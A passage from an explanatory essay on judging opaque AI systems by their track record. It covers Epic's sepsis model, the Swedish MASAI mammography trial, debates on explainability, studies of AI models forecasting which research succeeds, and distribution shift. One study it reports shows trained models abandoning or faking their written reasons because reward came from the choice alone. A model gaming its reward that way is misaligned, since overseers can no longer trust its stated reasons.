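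A later University of Michigan study of about 77,000 patients, described in the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), tested directly how much the model depended on doctors. When the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Chance would give 50%. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs in the records that doctors were already worried.

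A model that chooses research could build an impressive record in the same way. If its data show that a famous scientist has joined a project, or that a laboratory has doubled its budget, its choices may repeat other people's judgment. It would then score well on past projects but be no help in judging a proposal that nobody has backed yet. A fair test would use only information from before anyone had formed a view of the project.

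The sepsis model's use in hundreds of hospitals doesn't amount to hundreds of independent tests of whether it works, especially since many health systems adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients. Several teams have now done those checks. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients and put the model's AUC at 0.65. In one group of nine hospitals it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's figure for the sepsis model was too high, but for a different model, which predicts whether patients will deteriorate, the combined AUC was 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. A hospital couldn't have known from Epic's figures alone which of the two models to trust.

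The sepsis model may have been useful despite its weak results. In 2019 MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial with nearly 600 emergency patients. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* (2021), doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts for some patients but not for others. Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that they got antibiotics a little under an hour sooner. The trial was small and took place in one emergency department, but it measured patient outcomes, which an AUC does not. A mediocre predictor may still help if it prompts a busy team to act and a pharmacist is ready to respond.

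Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first was a fixed formula that added up weighted facts about a patient. The second combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret, and hospitals train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the original's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right.

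False alarms are still common. The researchers set the alert level at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged didn't have it. The alert score needed to catch that share was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study.

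Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the new version saves lives, so that remains unclear. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports favourable but weak evidence from one health system. After clinicians could see the model's scores, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% the researchers expected from earlier data. The study wasn't randomised, and the period with visible scores ran from late August to late December, missing most of the winter. Sepsis was also less common during that period, so the patients may have been healthier to begin with.

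The second version of Epic's sepsis model is more opaque than the first and predicts better. The improvement may not come from its complexity, since Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and let hospitals train the model locally. But the first version's main faults were a badly chosen outcome and too little outside testing, and its readable formula did not protect anyone from them.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

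The strongest favourable case is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in mammography, the X-ray screening used to find breast cancer early. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

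Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method. In earlier reports from the trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading work fell by 44%. But finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The researchers therefore chose *interval cancers* as their main measure. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, and they tend to be aggressive. If the AI system were leading radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, more interval cancers should appear.

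Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that, after two years of follow-up, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, that was 82 cases against 93. The 12% difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI-supported method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and it narrowly met that standard. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was the same.

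This is the kind of evidence London asked for. The researchers tested the system on the task it would perform, compared it with ordinary care, and followed the women long enough to find out what the screening had missed. Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. But the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and its results apply to the version it used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a newer one on other women's mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but was no better at flagging interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Regulators have to decide how much retesting an updated tool needs.

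A laboratory could learn from the MASAI trial but would find it hard to copy. The researchers needed more than 100,000 women and nearly five years to establish that one narrow use of AI was no worse than the existing method, and they kept a radiologist involved in every case. Radiologists could not see how the system reached its score, but they could examine the spots it marked and decide whether each resembled a tumour. The laboratory's model gives its researchers only a ranking and some paragraphs with no substance.

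### Should medical AI have to explain itself?

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that regulators should not generally require explanations as well as tests. They distinguish an *interpretable* model, which people can read directly, from an *explainable* one, which is a black box with a second algorithm that learns to imitate its outputs in a simpler form. Doctors see the imitation as the explanation, but it may have little to do with how the black box reached its answer, and a tiny change in an image can produce a quite different explanation. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" and think it could make doctors overconfident. They want regulators to ask for more clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices. When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most medical AI devices because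 they resembled something already on the market, usually without any trial.

The paragraphs that the laboratory's model wrote about the revived method could easily produce ersatz understanding. A researcher who finds them persuasive may trust the model more without learning anything about why it chose the method. Babic and colleagues' advice to ignore such paragraphs and examine the track record would serve the laboratory well.

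They make an exception, though, that covers much of research funding. If a model decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they think it should be interpretable from the start, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, because people who compete for a scarce resource are owed a fair procedure. Similarly, applicants turned down by a public grant agency can reasonably ask why. A company choosing among its own projects owes its staff much less of an explanation, so an opaque model with an excellent record might be acceptable there but not at the agency.

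Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability more broadly in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022). They argue that a more accurate model doesn't help patients unless doctors use its output well. People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than they do, and they are more likely to reject one that seems opaque. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand and use could therefore save more lives. Reversing London's charge, they suggest that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice. They also note that, as of 2022, there was little evidence that even the most accurate systems benefited patients.

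A model's accuracy and its benefit to patients can differ. In the MetroHealth trial, for example, a model with poor accuracy elsewhere seems to have helped patients. But this gap doesn't by itself favour interpretable models. Doctors may misuse a model they understand, and the MASAI trial has since given better evidence that a system with an unexplained score can improve screening. Trials that measure patients' health can show whether a particular model helps, because they test the model together with doctors' reactions to it.

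Both sides of this argument mostly assume that an interpretable model will be less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, give a mathematical reason for thinking so. If *A* is the set of all possible models for a task and *E* is the set of those that people can understand, then *E* is part of *A*, and

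best accuracy in *E* ≤ best accuracy in *A*.

This is true of the best models that could exist, but a hospital has to choose among those that people have built. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues cite, argues that developers who can read a model find faults in it and in their data, and so end up with a more accurate model. Caruana's experience supports her. His team's newer readable models seem to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, and people can edit out a dangerous pattern once they find it. Rudin's claim is most convincing for data like these, with a modest number of meaningful measurements. It is harder to defend for images, though she and others cite some successes there.

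Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus, nor any trend towards one. They were persuaded by the arguments against letting black boxes act on their own, but not by the arguments against letting them advise a clinician. They complain that many writers treat using an opaque tool as handing over the decision. Their distinction is close to the one between taking advice and deferring. It helps the researchers less than it helps a clinician, because a clinician who doubts an alert can examine the patient, while the researchers have already examined the tenth proposal and still expect it to fail.

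The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* describes another position, in which Pierce and colleagues hold that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about a current patient, and that the best reason to want a causal explanation is that it could improve future care. A patient whose mood is stable on lithium benefits whether or not anyone understands how the drug works. A laboratory, however, usually wants more than one successful project. If the revived method works and nobody knows why the model predicted it would, the researchers will have a better training method but may be no better at choosing the next one, and they will have to consult the model again.

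## What record do AI systems have at choosing research?

Since 2025, researchers have been testing how often AI models choose research well, and the answer depends heavily on what they count as a right choice. Models trained on past outcomes are fairly good at predicting which of two methods scored higher, or which of two papers received more citations. General-purpose models have been much worse at matching the preferences of experienced researchers. In most of these tests the model's choice had no consequences, so a high score is weaker evidence than it seems.

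### Which of two methods works better

The clearest example of outcome training comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The model had to predict which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs and let it search older papers for related results. Then they tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. They marked an answer wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two methods.

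After extra training by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was right 77% of the time. Before that training, it scored about 52% even with the same search tool, and other leading models of the time did little or no better than guessing. The 77% came from training on outcomes alone. When the model was instead trained to write out its reasoning first, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, it scored only 48%, so a laboratory that had insisted on the version with reasons would have got a model no better than chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning in those examples was unsound, since the model was close to guessing when it wrote them.

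Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Groups of five judged 45 pairs on topics they knew. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but this slightly overstates human accuracy because Wen and colleagues identified the best researchers from the same 45 pairs. Someone tossing a coin would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time, so the system was probably doing better than chance. But its lead over the majority vote was only seven pairs, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, presumably less time than a team would spend deciding how to use a year's compute.

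A further test comes closer to the laboratory's situation. It used 35 unpublished ideas, about half from an AI system and half from human experts. Researchers had carried out every idea, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with an existing method and dropped the ties. The system being tested picked the winner in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show much, and a model that had merely learned to pick existing methods could also score well if most of the new ideas failed.

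The system can't explain its choices, so Wen and colleagues tested whether it relied on misleading shortcuts. Papers usually report that their own new method won, so a model could do well by always choosing the newer one. But the system was about as accurate when the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea didn't mislead it much. Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring ideas with more advanced mathematics, and tested the 289 that fitted the data well enough to check. For 34 of them, accuracy fell below 62% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. A laboratory could run tests like these on its own model even if the model can't explain its choices. But the tests can only catch faults that somebody thinks to test for, and Wen and colleagues accept that the system may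 still rely on misleading patterns.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got similar results from a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, and kept 869 pairs for testing. They too counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. Their model scored 77.1% when trained only on outcomes and 71.35% when trained to give reasons as well. GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.10%.

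The test methods came from the same years as the training methods, though, so these scores show that the model had learned a pattern, but not that it could predict later research. Mule and colleagues also tested the models on 705 pairs from outside NLP, with results reported in 2024 or later. The model trained only on outcomes fell to 45.7%, the best version with reasons scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Tossing one coin per pair and keeping that answer in both orders would score 50%, more than any of them. The models may still have had some predictive ability, because they lost marks whenever their answer changed with the order.

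The models' reasons often got worse during training. One version stopped writing any, because it could earn most of its reward without them. Another came to give only superficial reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent" when neither description had a date. Yet that version scored 49.1% on the unfamiliar fields, the best result there, so a model's reasons can deteriorate while its choices hold up. Even the version that kept giving coherent reasons was trained mainly to choose correctly, so it is unclear whether its reasons describe how it chose.

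### Citations and journals

Some kinds of research have no benchmark scores, so researchers have trained models on a *proxy outcome*, an early, measurable result that stands in for the one that matters. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations. They trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers published up to 2024, each pair from the same field and period, with one paper cited far more than the other. Their best model picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% with no special training, and the difference of 11 pairs is too small to show which model is better.

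On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, the best model was right 83.1% of the time, so the skill lasted at least a short time beyond that period. Tong and colleagues also assembled 541 pairs in which both papers had links to the same academic and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs, which suggests the model wasn't just recognising famous authors or institutions.

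It is less clear what the model had learned to recognise. It also predicted which of two papers had received more attention online, with 86.3% accuracy, and which had received better scores from peer reviewers at a leading machine-learning conference, with 88.5% accuracy. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence of a general scientific judgment. The first result could also mean that the model had learned what attracts publicity, but the second is harder to explain that way, since reviewers are supposed to assess quality. A bigger problem for the laboratory is that the model read titles and abstracts of finished papers, and abstracts usually say what the researchers found, while someone choosing a project has to decide before there are any findings.

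Tong and colleagues then used their citation model to train a second model to propose new ideas. Three other AI models rated its ideas as more promising than those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so this shows only that the training produced ideas that other models rated more highly.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on where articles had appeared rather than on citations, because citations take years to build up and depend on the authors' connections and the journal's prestige. Their main test used 120 management articles published after June 2025, each reduced to a short pitch giving only the research question and theory. The task was to say which of four tiers of journal had published the article, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Their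 best model was right on 59.2%, while eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually. On the 89 pitches where one answer got the most votes from them, that answer was right 41.6% of the time.

The editors did badly even though editors' decisions had determined the correct answers. Gong and colleagues argue that individual reviewers are very inconsistent, but that thousands of their decisions over many years still sort articles into fairly stable tiers, and a model can learn from all those decisions at once. This explanation is plausible, and it is a good argument for outcome training in general. But the comparison favoured the model, which had studied 4,479 pitches labelled with their tiers, while the editors had no such practice and normally see an article's methods and results. Each pitch also had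 ratings from only about three editors, so the majority vote was weak.

In the other seven social sciences, where Gong and colleagues had no human panels, their best models scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. As in Wen and colleagues' work, training a model to reason before answering made it worse; it scored 40.3% in management. The models' confidence was also a better guide to accuracy than people's. Across the eight fields, the most confident tenth of the models' predictions were correct 94.6% of the time on average, while the editors' confidence did not predict their accuracy. A foundation could follow such a model's most confident recommendations and send the rest to a panel.

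But a funder would first have to decide whether it wants what the model predicts. A journal's tier shows what editors and reviewers thought of an article, and they may have admired a study whose findings turn out to be false. All 120 pitches also came from published articles, so a model trained this way has no examples of projects that collapsed halfway, which are one of the main things a funder would like to avoid.

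### Agreement with researchers

When the outcomes of research choices aren't available, an AI system's choices can only be compared with people's judgments. Baig, Joren and Benton made this comparison using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals. A pair entered the test only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared that researcher's preference with scores from colleagues who hadn't discussed the proposals with them, and found 77% agreement. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model they tested in August 2026, agreed with the researcher's preference 60% of the time, and every other model was within the range that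 guessing could produce.

Baig and colleagues also report that Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. This overweighting would have been much harder to find from a list of right and wrong answers. One clue came from the models' short justifications, which relied on the question 42% of the time for same-question pairs and 5% of the time for the others.

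Nobody carried out the proposals, so even a perfect score would show only that a model could stand in for these researchers. It would be no reason to fund a project they had ranked last.

*IdeaTaste* compares models with a whole research community instead of a few individuals. AI agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature published by the end of 2025. The test measures how closely these proposals resemble human papers from 2026, relative to how closely those papers resemble one another. The agents reached about 26% of this human standard in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They often found the same problems as the human researchers but seldom the same approaches, and using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap.

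A model that could see what everyone else had missed would produce many proposals that resemble no human paper, so experts rated a sample without knowing which ideas came from AI. They gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals that matched no human paper, and the gap between AI proposals and human papers was widest on how likely the work was to succeed. These ratings are evidence against the agents having found overlooked opportunities, but they don't settle the question, because the experts were predicting success and might have rated the revived training method just as low.

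Scoring a model's ideas by whether later papers match them can also reward vagueness. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for up to five ideas at a time and checked whether later papers pursued them, in 624 rounds covering 52 topics. Models from the older Qwen2.5 family scored higher than GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored lower. A separate check found that Qwen2.5's ideas were broader, which makes them easier for some later paper to match. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from this breadth. Any track record based on a model's predictions would have the same problem unless the model had to be specific.

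### A better next step than the researcher's

Anthropic has tested its models on decisions from its own research. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, it identified 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that temporarily led the work astray. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

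The rise from 51% to 64% is reasonable evidence that the models improved, since both were tested on the same moments, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a good next step 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a test using only the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will still choose well 80% of the time and look far better than the researcher. The researcher would have the same apparent advantage if the test used only the moments when the model chose badly. Anthropic itself says that the comparison isn't like for like.

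It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, and *f* is the share of decisions that are detours, its overall share of wins would be

64*f* + 20(1 − *f*) per cent.

This passes 50% only when *f* is above about 68%, so the researchers would still do better than the model unless they went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The calculation is rough, because the first set is biased in the model's favour and the second is equally biased against it, and because many decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong. A random sample of moments would give a much better answer.

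Using a model as the judge adds a different problem. The judge had a record of where the researcher's step led, but nobody ever took the step the model suggested, so the judge had to guess its result. A suggestion can look excellent to the judge and still lead to a worse detour. The judge and the models making the suggestions were also all versions of Claude, so they may have made the same mistakes about what would work. Anthropic collected the second set to check whether the judge simply favoured Claude's suggestions, and the 20% figure is some reassurance that it didn't, but that figure can't show what would have happened if a researcher had followed them.

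### From pairs to a choice among many

The laboratory has ten candidates, while most of these tests offer two. A simple model gives some idea of what accuracy on pairs is worth in a larger choice. Assume that the values of the possible projects follow a bell curve, and that the AI model's ratings track those values imperfectly, with errors that also follow a bell curve. If the model is right about a random pair with probability *P*, then taking its top-rated project captures, on average, this share of what a perfect chooser would gain over picking at random:

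sin(π(*P* − ½)).

The share is 75% at an accuracy of 77%, 43% at 64% (roughly what Wen and colleagues' system achieved on unpublished ideas), and 31% at 60%. A modest advantage in comparing pairs can therefore be well worth having, even when there are ten or a hundred candidates.

The bell curve is a generous assumption, though, because in much ambitious research nearly everything fails and a few projects supply most of the value. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites DeepScientist, an AI research system that generated about 5,000 ideas, of which 21, or one in 238, led to genuine innovations. If a model could recognise 77% of such successes and reject 77% of the failures, about one in 72 of the ideas it approved would succeed. That would save more than two-thirds of the work for someone able to run hundreds of small experiments, but a person with enough compute for only one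 project would still fail about 99% of the time. The laboratory's ten candidates are surely better than DeepScientist's average idea, since researchers have already discarded the worst. But that makes them harder to tell apart, so a model that scores 77% on a mixed set of pairs may well do worse on these.

A test with two options also always has a winner, even if both are poor. All ten projects might be poor, and the best decision might be to run none of them and save the compute. A model that has learned only to pick the better of two ideas cannot recommend that. This is another reason to ask for forecasts instead of a ranking, because the laboratory could then set a minimum forecast for running a project.

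### When the choice decides what runs

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six leading models for such forecasts. Each model read seven recent NLP papers and proposed small follow-up experiments, five at a time, working either alone or as a team of copies. For each experiment, the models set a threshold in advance and gave a probability that the result would pass it, and they ranked each set of five. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last. This avoids the usual gap in a chooser's record, where rejected projects have no outcomes because a laboratory can rarely try everything.

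The forecasts had some value. Their Brier score was 0.192, where lower is better, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who gave every experiment the same probability, based on how often experiments from the other papers had passed. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the five descriptions, forecast about as well, so the first copy's reading and searching gave it no measurable advantage.

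The rankings were less impressive. A panel of three AI auditors picked the most valuable experiment in each set of five, and the models' first choices matched the panel's 38% of the time. Random picks would match 20% of the time, but taking whichever experiment was listed first worked about as well as the models' rankings. The rankings' estimated advantage over that rule was 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15. The models tended to write down their most obvious experiment first and then rank it first. When Kanke had models rank experiments they might not have written themselves, their first choices were less likely than random picks to go beyond the paper in an unobvious way. That would be a serious weakness in a model meant to find what experts overlook.

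Kanke's labels all came from AI models, with no human group for comparison. Every experiment was also going to run whatever its rank, and the models had this information, so they had little incentive to rank carefully. Kanke suggests giving a model a fixed budget to divide among its own proposals, and giving human researchers the same budget.

The TasteVal tests already do something like this within a single problem. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each model up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and let it decide which experiments to run. The same separate agent wrote the code for everyone. A poor choice used up some of the model's limited time. Opus 5.5, the model that outdid the human experts, was 2.3 times as efficient with its compute as the best expert on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight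 tasks and the results varied greatly between them. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can choose experiments well when something depends on it. Jaffe and Sherburn also found signs of limits to that ability. On four of the tasks, they hid the scoring rule, so the model had to work out what counted as progress. The efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half or more, although four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas. Most of the better ones combined known methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this may partly reflect the tasks. The models' record is still one of combining existing ideas efficiently, which is quite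 different from seeing promise in a method that the field has abandoned.

A model can also save compute by predicting which experiments aren't worth running. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that write programs to solve machine-learning problems. These agents normally run each program to see how well it does, but the agent in this study first predicted which candidates would do better, then ran programs to check. Its predictions were right only 61.5% of the time on 18,438 pairs of candidates, but it reached good solutions six times as fast as agents that relied on running everything, and its final results were 6% better.

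Here predictions did decide how to use the compute, and following them helped. They didn't have to be very accurate, because a wrong one wasted little compute and the agent soon found out. Medallion could succeed with a small edge for much the same reason. Neither Zheng and colleagues' agent nor the models in TasteVal had to make a single large commitment and wait months to learn whether it was right. Their success is therefore a good argument for letting a model choose among many small experiments, but a much weaker one for letting it choose the laboratory's project for the year.

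People seem to have kept making the larger decisions, at least until early 2026. Kanke cites a METR report on the risks from AI agents inside four leading AI companies, covering February and March of that year. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. If a company has started doing so since then, it has begun to build the kind of record the laboratory needs.

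## Does a good record still count when conditions change?

If an AI company starts letting agents set its research agenda, it will learn how good their choices were under the conditions at the time. *Distribution shift* is a change between the conditions in which a track record was earned and those in which people rely on it. Some shifts leave a record usable after a small correction, while others make it almost worthless.

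### What can change

A track record loses the least value when the kinds of project change but the same features still lead to success. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. What makes something a cat hasn't changed, but the program was trained only on photographs.

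Suppose a foundation's model is right about 80% of familiar projects and 40% of novel ones, while its expert panel is right about 60% of both. If a share *s* of the projects is novel, the model's overall accuracy is

80(1 − *s*) + 40*s* = 80 − 40*s* per cent.

| Share of novel projects | Always follow the model | Always follow the panel | Follow the model on familiar projects, the panel on novel ones |
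|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 60% | 78% |
| 25% | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 75% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The model's overall accuracy falls from 76% to 40% because more of the projects are novel, not because it gets worse at either kind. It was always inaccurate on novel projects, but this had little effect on its overall record while nearly all the projects were familiar. A foundation that had separated familiar from novel projects in its record could have predicted every number in the table, though it might have had too few cases to be confident. If 20 of its 200 past projects were novel, the model would have been right about roughly eight of them, and a chooser as good as the panel would get eight or fewer right about 6% of the time.

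Sorting the record helps only if the features that led to success in the past still do. *Concept shift* is a change in how features relate to outcomes. Suppose that methods that save memory have usually succeeded because computer chips had too little of it. When chips with plenty of memory arrive, similar proposals start to fail, but a model trained on the old results keeps recommending them. Renaissance may have had this problem in 2020, when it blamed its losses partly on models trained on historical data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind of dataset shift for any system that learns from examples, because no system can withstand arbitrary changes in that relationship.

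Missing information is a common cause of concept shift in tabular data, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). In the chip example, the model's data didn't include how much memory the chips had, so the new proposals look just like the old ones. With that information, someone could have noticed that the new chips were an unfamiliar case.

The developer may also replace the model making the choices while the projects stay the same. In Anthropic's test of next steps in research, its models improved considerably within five months. A foundation that made 200 choices a year and changed models every five months would have about 83 choices from each version, far short of the 195 needed to tell a 60% hit rate from guessing. It can learn something sooner by giving both versions the same proposals. If they make the same yes-or-no call on 95% of them,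 their hit rates on those proposals can't differ by more than five percentage points, however the projects turn out. Most of the old record then still applies, though the new version can't be much better either.

### Why research is exposed

A hospital's next thousand patients will mostly resemble its last thousand, but research projects are often worth funding because nobody has done anything like them. When one succeeds, people move on to questions it made possible. A model trained on past projects will therefore keep getting cases that its data don't cover.

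Someone who chooses research projects can protect their success rate by staying close to what is already known, and AI systems seem inclined to do so. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had agents generate 219,655 ideas in 155 areas of science, starting from five published papers at a time. They used numerical representations of the texts' content to measure how far each idea was from its starting papers. The average distance was 0.322 for the AI ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same work, even though the agents had been told to seek novelty. The AI ideas also covered fewer of the next year's most common research keywords (28.5%, compared with 36.5% for the human papers). Most of the models were small, but GPT-5.4, the strongest, stayed closest to its starting papers. The agents were proposing projects rather than choosing among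 them, but if a model's record came mostly from ideas like these, it would contain little evidence about bolder ones.

A successful chooser can also change its own field. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used the title phrase for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described. The effect can make a prediction come true or make it fail. A video site prominently displays the videos it predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch them. But when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers fill it.

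If a model's research picks become known for doing well, other laboratories may rush to the same topics. Scientific prizes give some idea of how large such a rush might be. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) compared prizewinning topics to others in the same discipline that had been growing just as fast. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers, gained 37% more newcomers and attracted 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists. The comparison can't prove that the prizes caused the growth, since committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to take off. But if a respected model had a similar effect, the extra talent could make its picks succeed. The crowd could also use up the easy discoveries, so that the next project on the topic would be worth less than expected from the model's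 record.

A model can have an excellent record because people act on its forecasts. Imagine pairs of equally good projects, each with a 60% chance of success if it gets the laboratory's best engineers and 20% if it doesn't. The laboratory always gives the engineers to the project that the model ranks higher. The model forecasts 60% for that project and 20% for the other, and over hundreds of pairs both forecasts match the results. They would match just as well if the model's choices were random, and they would fail if the laboratory stopped using the model to assign its engineers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that it is always possible to find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of calibration, but adds that such predictions aren't always desirable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the situation to an echo chamber, because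 data collected while people are acting on a model may never contradict it.

Studies disagree on whether AI is already narrowing science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) links the use of AI tools to a narrower range of research. The work covered 41.3 million papers, and the University of Chicago's summary gives the reduction in topics studied as 4.63%. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the words and technical terms in papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that science had stayed diverse. Computer science seemed to be an exception, and the study's explanation is that the field has concentrated on subjects such as deep learning. Neither study looked at models that choose projects, so their effect could be larger.

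### Anthropic's automated researchers

In an April 2026 experiment, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap between two language models. The researchers also tried the agents' methods elsewhere, so the experiment shows what can happen to a research result when conditions change. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the experiment, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A small model labelled which of two chatbot replies was better, with many mistakes, and the agents had to find a way to train a larger model on those labels. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed.

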